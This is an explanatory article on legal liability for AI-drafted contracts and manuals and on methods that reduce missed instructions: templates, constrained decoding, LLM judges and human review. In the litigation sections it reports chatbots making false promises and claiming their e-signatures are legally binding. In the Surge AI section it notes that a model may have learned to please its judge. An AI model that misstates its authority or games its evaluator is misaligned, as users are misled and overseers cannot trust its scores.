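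Causation is often harder to prove than carelessness. In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that clients who sue a lawyer over a bad deal must show that, without the lawyer's error, they would have gotten a better deal or been better off with no deal. So a client can't win just by showing that the draft missed an instruction. If the lawyer asked an AI model for 150 words and accepted 160, the client probably lost nothing.

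### Why a signature binds the company

In US contract law, a signature generally binds a signer who had a fair chance to read the document, even if they didn't read it. A company can't escape a bad clause by proving that a model wrote it. The other side sees only the signed text and can't tell how carefully anyone prepared it. Without this rule, a company could keep the mistakes that favored it and disown the rest.

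There are exceptions for fraud and for some one-sided mistakes, especially those the other side knew about or should have noticed. If a model writes a price of $1,500 for pumps that both sides know cost about $150,000, the buyer probably can't hold the seller to it. A buyer would be much less likely to notice that the word "merchantability" was missing.

Publishing a text can also create liability, even without a signature. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument, found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The correct rule was elsewhere on the website, but the tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have known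 which part of the site to trust.

A company that publishes model-drafted terms is in a weaker position than Air Canada was, because it could have read them first.

### Manufacturers and faulty instructions in US law

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of US law, treats a product as defective if its manual is inadequate in a specific way: reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk, and their absence makes the product not reasonably safe. State law varies in the details.

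An injured user has to show that the instructions were inadequate and that better ones would have prevented the injury. Many states presume that the user would have followed an adequate warning. The manufacturer can rebut that presumption, for example by proving that the user never opened the manual.

A mechanic burned while following the invented filter procedure from the previous section would have a good case, because the procedure's message about hot oil comes too late and understates the danger. Manufacturers generally needn't warn of obvious dangers, so the manufacturer might reply that any experienced mechanic knows about hot oil.

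Showing that it had asked for a WARNING before the first step in its prompt wouldn't help the manufacturer, because its duty concerns the manual it supplied. The prompt would probably hurt its case by proving that the manufacturer knew about the danger.

A business that only publishes information is much harder to sue. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to treat the book's contents as a product. Earlier courts had applied product liability to aeronautical charts, but the Ninth Circuit said the charts were different because they were highly technical tools, comparable to a compass.

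A maintenance procedure consists of words, like the encyclopedia, but a mechanic uses it much as a pilot uses a chart. If a mechanic sued an AI developer over a procedure, both sides could therefore find support in *Winter*.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can legitimately expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, including the labeling and "the instructions for its assembly, installation, use and maintenance". A safety step missing from the manual can therefore make a press defective even if the machine works perfectly. Liability doesn't depend on fault, so the manufacturer's careful review of the manual is no defense.

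According to the directive's preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes by a machine operator who loses concentration. A manufacturer therefore takes a risk if it relies on readers to notice an odd step in a manual.

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage: death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. The directive doesn't cover property that people use only for work, or data that they use even partly for work. The burned mechanic could claim for medical bills and lost income, but the employer couldn't claim under the directive for ruined tools or a lost day of production. A manufacturer can't limit its liability by contract, and national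 law can't cap it. Claims generally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

#### Is a model's output a product?

The directive settles an old argument by treating software as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. But information doesn't count as a product, so the rules don't cover the contents of an e-book, for example.

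The two statements are hard to apply to a language model, which is software that produces information. An injured mechanic might argue that the model is defective because it dropped a safety step that the user had explicitly asked for. The developer would reply that the harm came from the text, as it would have with a badly written book. The preamble gives the mechanic some support, since a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for harm that behavior causes. No court has yet had a chance to decide between these readings.

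Liability could depend on how the manufacturer uses the model. A chatbot used in the office to draft a paper manual isn't part of the machine, but one built into the control panel to tell operators how to clear a jam is probably a component. If a component makes the machine defective, the component's developer and the machine's manufacturer can both be liable, and the injured person can then claim the full amount from either.

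Developers can avoid liability if they prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. That would be difficult to prove for a missed constraint, because researchers have published failure rates for years.

The status of the output hardly matters when a contract clause is faulty, because the loss is usually purely economic. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that handle money. JPMorgan leaves its agent's losses with the client, and the directive makes companies liable for harm to people, not for lost money.

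Lawyers who use a chatbot for their own drafting probably don't become manufacturers either. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian app developer's guide to the rules, Januschewsky (2026) takes that view of a tax adviser who prepares client letters with ChatGPT. The adviser would still be liable for errors in the letters under the ordinary rules on professional work.

#### How many countries are ready?

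The original text applied the directive to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to December 8, so the directive also covers products placed on the market on December 9. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by December 9. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted only three that had finished by late summer.

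| Progress in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Twelve, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden |
| First steps, but no published draft | Seven, including Austria, France and Ireland |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain |

Germany's parliament later passed its law on October 8, and the official gazette published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky. Austria's justice ministry published a draft, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a new law in November, with a vote planned for November 25. The Swedish law would take effect on January 1, 2027, about three weeks after the deadline, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

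The delays matter to injured people because a directive generally doesn't let one private party sue another until national law provides for it. In a country that misses the deadline, courts must apply existing law, though they should interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

The new rules also make it easier for claimants to get evidence. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in an understandable form. They can also presume a defect or its effects when technical complexity makes these excessively difficult to prove. Reed Smith advises companies to find out now where they keep their records on design, testing and safety. A manufacturer that drafts manuals with a model should count its prompts and rejected drafts among those records. Reed Smith also warns that many member states don't protect communications with in-house lawyers from disclosure.

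Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first judgments will show when a software error entitles someone to compensation under Germany's new product liability law.

### Can users sue the AI developer?

Chatbot users normally accept terms that place most of the risk on them. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use required consumers to evaluate output before using it and said they should not treat it as a substitute for professional advice. The terms also limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid over the previous 12 months. Someone who paid $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, however large the loss the faulty document caused.

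Such terms don't bind an injured mechanic who never agreed to them, and courts often refuse to let a company exclude liability for its own fraud. Users who want more than a refund therefore tend to allege that the developer misled them.

*Craddock v. OpenAI*, the suit mentioned earlier, takes this approach. The plaintiff, who owns a bridal design business, filed it on July 7, 2026, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. She says she bought a premium ChatGPT subscription in 2025 to help with strategy and documents. According to the complaint, as Daily Journal reports it, ChatGPT wrote confidentiality agreements that were "incomplete, inconsistent, or insufficiently qualified", and she sent them to manufacturers believing they protected her better than they did.

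She also describes a conversation that ran from midnight to 5 a.m., in which she asked ChatGPT to sign contracts promising to tell the truth and keep her information confidential. She says it responded with an electronic signature and told her the signature was legally binding. She claims OpenAI broke that contract. Her other claims are for negligent and intentional misrepresentation, failure to warn, and violations of consumer protection law in California and Colorado.

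These are all allegations, and no ruling on them seems to have been published. OpenAI could not be reached for comment when the suit was reported. The plaintiff's main difficulty may be proving a loss. She alleges that the agreements created commercial risk and delay and left her designs vulnerable, but the news report doesn't mention a manufacturer that misused them. The report also doesn't quote her original prompts, so it's unclear whether ChatGPT missed an instruction or just wrote weak agreements.

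Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told the Daily Journal that the core question in such suits is whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisors. She expects courts to consider whether the plaintiff used the product properly, whether the warnings were sufficient, and how fixing the alleged defect would affect the product. The last question could favor a user who sues over a missed constraint, because a model that included every required word would be better for everyone, whereas one that refused all legal questions would be less useful.

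Other plaintiffs are testing different theories. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) calls GPT-4o a "defective product" and seeks damages and a court order requiring safeguards. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) reports that Nippon Life, which wasn't the user, sued OpenAI over advice that allegedly led a woman to breach her settlement with the insurer. Its claims include interference with a contract and practicing law without a license. If that theory succeeded, OpenAI's terms of use might offer little protection, because Nippon Life could be affected by the advice without accepting them.

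### The Hangzhou ruling

The Chinese case about a chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan, mentioned earlier, also dealt with the developer's responsibility for a wrong answer. The Hangzhou Internet Court's decision, reported in January 2026, is China's first on a claim for harm from a generative AI error. The user, Liang, was researching universities, and the chatbot gave the wrong location for a main campus. When he challenged the answer, the chatbot made the promise and suggested that he sue in that court. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan.

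He lost on both arguments. The promise didn't bind the developer, since an AI has no legal intent. The developer also wasn't at fault for the wrong answer. According to City News Service, the court found that the developer had met its obligations through its user agreement and disclaimers about possible errors. Neither side appealed.

The ruling isn't binding in the US, but a court there could well find the first argument persuasive against Craddock's electronic signature. The second argument depended on fault, so it would carry less weight in an EU claim for physical injury, where a disclaimer doesn't protect the manufacturer.

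Air Canada lost a fairly similar case, but it had put its chatbot on its own website to answer questions about its own fares, while Liang's chatbot gave general information about a university its provider didn't run. A seller that lets a chatbot state its warranty terms is in a position much closer to Air Canada's.

### The missing "merchantability", party by party

Suppose the seller's lawyer uses the warranty prompt from the first section and sends out the invented answer unchanged. The seller then sells pumps to a factory for $200,000. The pumps keep failing. The seller repairs them as Section 9.2 requires, but the factory loses $300,000 in production. Nothing in the contract excludes damages for lost production.

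The factory sues the seller for breach of the implied warranty of merchantability. The seller argues that disclaiming "all implied warranties" was plain enough, and it might win. If it loses, it may owe the $300,000, provided it had reason to foresee such losses.

The seller's next claim is against its lawyer. The lawyer owed the seller a duty of care, and omitting a word that the statute names is a strong sign of carelessness. Causation looks easier to prove than in many malpractice cases, because the factory had already accepted a clause meant to exclude every implied warranty and would probably have accepted the missing word too. The lawyer could argue that the clause was good enough and that the court got it wrong. Even if the seller wins against the factory, it might still claim from the lawyer the cost of defending a clause that should never have been in doubt.

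The lawyer could then try to recover from the AI developer. The terms of use and the lawyer's own duty to check the draft are serious obstacles. A claim for misrepresentation normally requires justified reliance, and it's hard to justify relying on a model to include a word when a search would have shown it was missing. A law firm that buys a specialized drafting tool may have negotiated better terms, so its contract with the vendor matters more than any general rule.

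The factory benefits from the omission, so it has no reason to sue the lawyer or the developer. It would also struggle to do so, because lawyers seldom owe a duty to the other side in a deal.

The prompt would affect each of these claims differently.

| Claim | Who gains from the written prompt | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Factory against seller | Neither, in most cases | The clause counts, not what the seller privately wanted |
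| Seller against lawyer | Mostly the seller | The lawyer knew that the word was necessary and had a checklist to compare with the draft |
| Lawyer against developer | Both, on different points | The model missed an explicit request, but the lawyer could easily have noticed |

If the prompt had never mentioned merchantability, the lawyer would look worse for not knowing the statute, and the developer could reply that nobody had asked for the word. A detailed prompt therefore protects a lawyer from being accused of ignorance, but makes failing to check the draft harder to excuse. Writing vaguer prompts for this reason would still be a mistake, because they would produce worse drafts.

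The seller would have no malpractice claim if it had used the model without a lawyer. It would have to bear the $300,000 itself or sue the developer, much as Craddock is doing. Small businesses are the most likely to draft contracts this way, so they carry the most risk.

If a pump burst and scalded a factory worker, however, the worker's product liability claim wouldn't normally depend on the disclaimer, whether or not it included the missing word.

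### Who pays in practice?

An insurer often pays in the end. In this example, the obvious source of payment would be the lawyer's professional liability policy. The seller's general liability policy probably wouldn't help, because such policies mainly cover injury and property damage, not badly drafted contracts. If an error in a manufacturer's manual led to an injury, however, the manufacturer's general liability policy probably would cover the claim.

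Reed Smith recommends that companies compare their product liability, cyber and technology insurance policies with the wider scope of the EU directive, and look closely at exclusions. Some insurers now exclude claims connected with generative AI, and the effect depends on the exclusion's wording. An exclusion for AI products that a company sells might not affect a lawyer who drafts with ChatGPT, but an exclusion for any claim arising from the use of AI could leave that lawyer without cover if a missing word led to a claim.

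### Should developers bear more of the loss?

EU politicians disagree about who should be liable. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove but wouldn't have made developers liable without fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for new rules in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview with Jahangir (2026).

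*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that people hold its manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act, parts of which aren't yet in force. But the AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and sell AI systems, and it doesn't provide a scheme for compensating a business that loses money on a bad contract.

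The charger comparison works better for manuals than for contracts. A charger has one use, and its manufacturer can predict what happens if it fails. An AI developer doesn't know whether a clause will go into a $5,000 contract or a $50 million one, and charges the same subscription for both. If developers had to cover the losses from faulty clauses, they might raise prices or stop drafting contracts for the public, which would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. Lawyers already charge for taking responsibility for the contracts they draft, and carry insurance for it.

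On the other hand, only the developer can improve the model. Using the invented figures from earlier, a million disclaimers would cause $100 million in expected losses, and halving the omission rate would prevent $50 million of that. Under the usual terms of use, the developer would owe almost none of that money either way, so its incentive to improve the model has to come from reputation and competition. Users also can't negotiate the terms, and many bought the product because of what the developer said it could do.

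Users still have the cheaper way to deal with a missing word. A million searches for the word, at $5 each, would cost $5 million and prevent nearly all of the loss. If developers paid for every omission, some lawyers would stop searching, and the total cost would rise.

The answer changes for semantic constraints. If a lawyer needs half an hour to confirm that a clause keeps the buyer's remedies intact, the check costs $150, which is more than the $100 expected loss in the example. Careful users would reasonably skip it, and a better model would be the only affordable way to prevent the loss. That is the best economic argument for making developers pay more, and it's stronger for consumers who couldn't do the check at all. But these are also the cases where a court would find it hardest to decide whether the model had missed the instruction.

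Verifiable constraints are easier to cover by contract. A company that sells drafting software to law firms could guarantee that every clause contains the words the user listed, because its program can check for them before the lawyer sees the draft. The company could price the guarantee and cap its liability without waiting for new legislation.

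## Which checks and methods reduce the failures?

Software can guarantee that a warranty disclaimer contains the word "merchantability", but no known method guarantees that a draft meets all eight requirements in the warranty prompt. The methods apply at different stages. A developer can train the model to follow instructions better, a user can ask it to plan or try again, a drafting tool can set part of the text in advance, and programs or people can check the result.

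### Planning, retries and reasoning

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. For planning, she told the models to write a plan before the answer. For self-correction, she gave each model its own answer to check and revise. For retries, she ran each prompt five times and counted a success if any of the five answers met every constraint. She looked mainly at the breaking point, the number of constraints at which fewer than half of the answers are fully right.

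| Remedy | Models | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Planning first | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | No consistent change |
| Self-correction | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0, 4 and 12 percentage points more fully correct answers |
| Best of five attempts | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick | At most 22 to 24 points more fully correct answers |

Planning didn't help even though two of the models wrote a plan every time. The breaking point of GPT-5.5, the strongest model, fell from eight constraints to seven. Vasileva compared these runs with others that had the same output limit but no plan. A higher limit alone raised DeepSeek's breaking point from three constraints to five, so someone who asks for a plan and gets a better draft may only be seeing the benefit of a longer output.

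Self-correction and retries typically delayed the breaking point by one or two constraints. Retries should have done much better if each attempt were a fresh chance. When a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt and the attempts are independent, at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time would succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time, a gain of 53 points. Vasileva's models gained only about two fifths of what independence predicts. Their five answers nearly always differed in wording but tended to fail in the same way.

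Retries also require a way to recognize the good answer. Vasileva's programs did this automatically, but a lawyer who wants a sound fraud exception would have to read all five drafts.

Letting a model reason before it answers has a larger measured effect. In COMPLEXIF, Xu and colleagues found that reasoning raised the share of fully correct answers from 22.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.5 27B and from 16.0% to 28.0% for the smaller Qwen3.5 9B. They suggest that reasoning lets a model plan around the constraints and check them before it answers. Since planning alone had no effect in Vasileva's test, the checking may matter more, though neither study separates the two. Reasoning also made the responses about eight times as long, which makes them slower and more expensive to produce.

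### Training on long lists of requirements

Surge AI wrote 1,000 practice examples in the style of its ComplexConstraints test and used them to train Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A judge model scored the answers, and the training reinforced the ones that scored well. On prompts held back from training, the share of criteria met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, close to the 73.9% met by a Qwen3 model about 60 times as large.

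The improvement carried over to two tests that Surge AI hadn't trained the model on. The share of fully correct tasks rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, which tests longer conversations. The model was also less likely to leave a task unfinished. When asked for a restaurant's staff schedule before training, it wrote "NEED COVERAGE" for every shift. After training, it produced a full schedule and flagged only the shifts that nobody could fully staff.

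Surge AI sells training data, so it has an interest in showing that such data works. Because a judge model supplied the scores during training, some of the gain may also come from the model learning what the judge rewards rather than how to follow instructions, although the results on the other tests make this less likely to be the whole explanation. A rate of 73.4% is still far too low for drafting. With ten independent criteria, about 4.5% of answers would meet them all, compared with 0.4% before training.

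Training works best with accurate scores. *VerIF* (2025) describes a training method in which code scores constraints such as length and a language model scores constraints such as style. The method then averages or multiplies the two scores. Multiplying suits contracts better because a draft that scores zero on either part scores zero overall.

Few law firms or manufacturers will train a model themselves, so most will get these gains by switching to a newer one. Those that do train a model should test it afterward on every kind of constraint. Saab's fine-tuned model, for example, learned the approved words but often stopped separating the steps.

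### Templates and clause libraries

A model can't drop a word that it never has to write. A template keeps the fixed text of a document and leaves blanks for the details, and a clause library is a collection of approved clauses. For the warranty disclaimer, a drafting tool could work like this:

1. A lawyer writes a disclaimer with the word "merchantability", bold type, four subclauses and the fraud exception.
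2. The tool stores the text and locks it, leaving a blank for the number of the section with the express warranty.
3. When someone requests a disclaimer, the model picks the clause and fills in the blank.
4. The tool inserts the locked text unchanged.

Using a clause template guarantees the clause's wording and layout, but the model can still pick the wrong clause or fill in the wrong section number. A clause that works for a sale between businesses may fail in a consumer contract, where some jurisdictions require different wording.

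One of the errors that Spellbook found in signed contracts shows the problem with blanks. The terms of a technology company's 30-year bonds said that interest starts to accrue on the maturity date, so, read literally, the bonds never pay interest. A template would have accepted this, because the blank did contain a date. A program could compare the two dates, but only if somebody had thought of that rule beforehand.

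Some companies' contracts contain fewer errors than others', and Spellbook suggests this is probably because of better templates, more standardized playbooks and more layers of review. That is plausible, but the difference could have other causes.

Engineers tried to automate whole manuals long before language models existed. *Automatic Generation of Technical Documentation* describes IDAS, a project from 1990 to 1993 that generated help messages for users of circuit-board testing machines. The software built each sentence from a database of facts about the machine. If an engineer recorded a new power supply in the database, every text that mentioned the power supply would change.

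Developers could also give such a system a list of required content, such as safety information, and have it print a warning if the database lacked an item. A language model might fill the same gap with something plausible. But the rules had to be precise enough for a computer to apply, and somebody had to enter all the facts.

The IDAS project also produced a simpler system that relied mainly on prewritten text. By the time of the paper, the companies involved seemed more likely to adopt the simpler system, because the sentence generator's benefits didn't justify its extra cost. A clause library has the same advantage today, at least for clauses that a firm uses often.

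### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding enforces formal rules while the model writes, by blocking any token that would break them. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) sets out the usual procedure:

1. The model computes a probability for every possible next token.
2. A checking program tests each token against the rules, given the text so far.
3. The program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero.
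4. The system picks the next token from those that remain, and the cycle starts again.

If the model gives token $j$ the probability $p_j$, and $m_j$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probability is

$$p'_j=\frac{m_j\,p_j}{\sum_i m_i\,p_i}$$

Suppose the model has written "Seller disclaims all implied warranties for the" and gives "Products" a probability of 50%, "Goods" 40% and "Items" 10%. If the rule forbids both "Products" and "Items", the model has to write "Goods". If the rule forbids only "Products", the probability of "Goods" rises to 80%, but the model still writes "Items" one time in five.

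The check has to look ahead to ensure that the text so far can still be continued into a valid text, as *ChopChop* (2025) explains. This allows it to enforce requirements that depend on the whole clause, such as including the word "merchantability" in at most 150 words. But if the model has written 149 words without it, the only valid next word is "merchantability", even if it makes no sense there. The finished clause would meet both formal requirements but might not exclude any warranty.

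In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) measured this gap between form and content by giving five small models 14 tasks that required data in a fixed structure, such as extracting prices from a receipt. Without constrained decoding, four of the models produced a valid structure on 78.6% to 92.9% of the tasks, so each failed on one to three. With constrained decoding, all five produced a valid structure every time.

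The content often improved too. Two models had written prices as text instead of numbers, and blocking the wrong format was enough to get the prices right. But in a task that required both a web search and an email, the smallest model still left out the email, because the formal rules accepted a single action. Another model included the email and got full marks, although the body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

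Strict rules can also make an answer worse. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) notes that constrained decoding often lowers accuracy on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. It proposes letting the model write a free draft first and applying the rules only when the model rewrites that draft in the required form. This order seems sensible for contracts, since the model can work out the fraud exception before dealing with the layout.

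Most lawyers couldn't set up constrained output in an ordinary chat window, because the drafting tool needs either control over the model's choice of tokens or a provider that offers the feature. For a single required word, it's easier to search the finished text.

### Programs and LLM judges

A finished draft can go through programs first and then to an LLM judge or a person. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes a system that automatically divides the checks between programs and a language model. A language model lists the constraints in a prompt and sorts them into logical and semantic ones. It then writes a short program to check each logical constraint and a question for a language model to check each semantic one. Users can add their own programs, so a law firm could add one that checks for its list of forbidden synonyms. The weak points are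 the listing, sorting and code-writing. If the model overlooks a constraint when listing them, the system never checks it.

LLM judges are useful for comparing models but less so for approving a particular clause. Xu and colleagues found that replacing one of COMPLEXIF's three judges with another moved a model's score by 5 to 9 percentage points but hardly changed the ranking of the models. GPT-5.5 gave 13 of the 14 models their lowest scores, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave 12 of them their highest.

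Pairs of judges agreed on 94% to 96% of individual requirements, but about nine in ten requirements pass under any judge, so two judges would agree on most of them by chance. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored only 0.53 to 0.64. The disagreements largely cancel out over thousands of requirements, but a lawyer checking one disclaimer gets only one verdict on the fraud exception and should treat it as a reason to look more closely, not as an approval. Xu and colleagues recommend using programs for format constraints because a program gives the same verdict every time.

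#### Reviewing national standards

Combining rules with models can help substantially, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents*. They planted 7,306 errors in 488 Chinese national standards, about 15 in each. The errors included wrong section orders, terms that didn't match their definitions, and "should" in place of "shall". To get credit, a reviewer had to name the right section, category and exact type of error.

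The GB/T-Reviewer system has one model agent read the whole document while others look for particular kinds of error. Simple programs scan the verbs, terms, section numbers and references. The system then merges the findings and removes duplicates.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model alone (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 52% | 0.328 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 51% | 0.319 |
| GPT-5.5 in GB/T-Reviewer | 73% | 0.509 |
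| People (two experts and three trained students) | 83% | 0.664 |

Removing the program scans lowered the system's score, but removing the agent that reads the whole document lowered it much more, to about 0.22. Narrow checks could not replace a full reading, even for a document with strict formal rules.

The overall score says little about how much work the system leaves for people. For a document with $G$ planted errors, of which the reviewer finds $T$ and also raises $F$ flags that match none, the score is

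$$\frac{T}{G}\,e^{-(G-T)/G}\left(1-0.15\,\frac{F}{F+100}\right)$$

A hundred unmatched flags lower the score by only 7.5%. The published averages imply that the best system raised roughly 145 or more of them per document, and that people raised at least 55. Some of these flags may point to planted errors but give them the wrong label, or may point to real flaws in the original standards. Still, an editor would have to go through all of them to find the useful ones.

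Terminology errors were the hardest for most of the models to find when they worked alone. GPT-5.6 Sol found 76% of the planted errors in document structure and 42% of those in words like "shall" and "may", but only 23% of those in terminology. If a model tells a lawyer that a contract uses "Goods" consistently, the lawyer should therefore not rely on that answer.

#### When counting terms is misleading

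A program that counts how often a text uses the approved term may misjudge the writing. *TERMJUDGE* (2026) notes that a good translator may use an abbreviation or a shorter form after the first mention. A program that accepts only the glossary's version marks these as errors. TERMJUDGE accepts exact matches automatically and sends the other cases to an LLM judge, which reads them in context.

This flexibility is less useful for contracts and STE manuals, which require one name for one thing, so a program that rejects every variant is usually right for them. But counting can also miss mistakes. If a contract defines both "Goods" and "Spare Parts" and the model writes "Goods" for both, every word is on the approved list, but the contract no longer distinguishes the two. TERMJUDGE has a label for the same fault in translations, where two source terms are translated the same way.

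The judge is unreliable. On about 3,400 terms in geoscience articles, it caught 61% of the errors that human annotators had marked, and 63% of the terms it flagged as errors were actually wrong. It also accepted 40 of 65 invented literal translations as real terms, and at least one of those verdicts described the term as established.

Preventing the errors may work better than judging them afterward. In the study, the share of wrong terms fell from 11.7% to 8.4% in translated research papers and from 18.6% to 9.3% in talks when the prompt included the glossary terms. The equivalent for a contract is to paste the definitions into the prompt instead of just asking for "consistent defined terms".

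### Who can check the warranty disclaimer?

The eight constraints in the warranty prompt need different checkers, and a person still has something to decide in most cases.

| Constraint | First check | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| At most 150 words | Program | Nothing, once the firm has settled whether the heading counts |
| Four subclauses | Program | Nothing |
| The word "merchantability" | Program | Whether the sentence excludes that warranty |
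| Only "Seller" and "Goods" | Program with a list of synonyms | Whether an unlisted word, such as "equipment", means the Goods |
| Conspicuous text | Program, for bold type and size | Whether a reasonable reader ought to notice it |
| Correct reference to Section 9.2 | Program, for the number | Whether Section 9.2 fits what the clause says about it |
| "Shall" for duties, "may" for permissions | LLM judge | Whether each sentence states a duty or a permission |
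| Exception for fraud | LLM judge | Whether the exception covers what the client needs |

Programs can make a large difference even if they cover only some of the constraints. As calculated earlier, a model that meets each of ten constraints 95% of the time meets them all in about 60% of drafts. If programs catch and correctly repair every breach of seven constraints, only the other three can fail, and the share of drafts that meet all ten rises to $0.95^{3}$, or about 86%.

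This calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The model's failures are independent.
- The programs detect every breach of the seven constraints.
- Every repair works and breaks nothing else.
- The model meets the other three constraints as often as the first seven.

If only 90% of the breaches are repaired correctly, the chance of meeting all the constraints is about 83% instead of 86%. Programs can handle about four of the warranty disclaimer's eight constraints, which would raise the chance of meeting all eight from 66% to 81%.

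The assumption about repairs is the most doubtful. A program can find that a clause has 160 words, but somebody or something has to shorten it. Giving the model a report of its breaches helps, at least with computer code, where *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) found substantial improvement across repeated rounds of repair. But when two constraints conflict, fixing one often breaks the other. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one check-and-repair system kept doing this until it ran out of attempts. A model that cuts ten words from the disclaimer might cut the fraud exception, so all the checks have to run again after each repair.

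### Doesn't a professional review everything anyway?

Professionals are supposed to read a contract or a maintenance procedure before anyone uses it, and careful review removes many errors. *For the record*, a review of research on automated medical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Human reviewers of the Chinese standards also found more errors than any model or system.

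But those reviewers missed 17% of the planted errors, even though finding errors was their whole task. People who review drafts as part of a busy job may do much worse. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, which the PCMED Project describes in *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies. Four of the replies contained errors. The physicians could edit each reply before sending it.

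In one study, 20 physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty draft replies unchanged, according to a summary by Epocrates. Between 13 and 15 of them failed to correct the errors adequately, yet 75% considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages* quotes the study as finding that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason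 to trust the rest. A lawyer who has seen ten good drafts in a row has a similar reason to trust the next one.

Neither experiment involved contracts or manuals, and the radiologists were reading images. According to the review, none of the studies it covers directly tested whether fluent text makes people more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. That effect seems likely, but the evidence so far shows only that people overlook errors in AI drafts and follow bad suggestions.

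Omissions leave no visible gap in a contract or a manual, and according to *For the record*, they may be especially hard to spot in medical notes too. Checking the draft against the prompt one requirement at a time should help, since the prompt lists what the draft should contain.

Some people don't check at all. By June 9, 2026, a database of court decisions had identified 1,598 cases involving invented citations or other AI hallucinations, according to the Law Gazette (2026). This count can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate. Looking up a citation is easier than judging whether an exception is missing. In the same article, David Howorth, a director at the document automation company Avvoka, calls invented citations the most obvious kind of AI error.

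In the earlier calculation, programs raised joint success to 86% and left three constraints for a person to check. The final rate depends on how good that reviewer is. One who catches and fixes 83% of the remaining breaches, like the people checking the Chinese standards, would raise it to about 97%. One who fixes only 30%, roughly like the physicians, would raise it to about 90%. A firm could test its own reviewers by planting a few breaches in practice drafts, such as a stray "Products" or a deleted exception, and counting how many they find.
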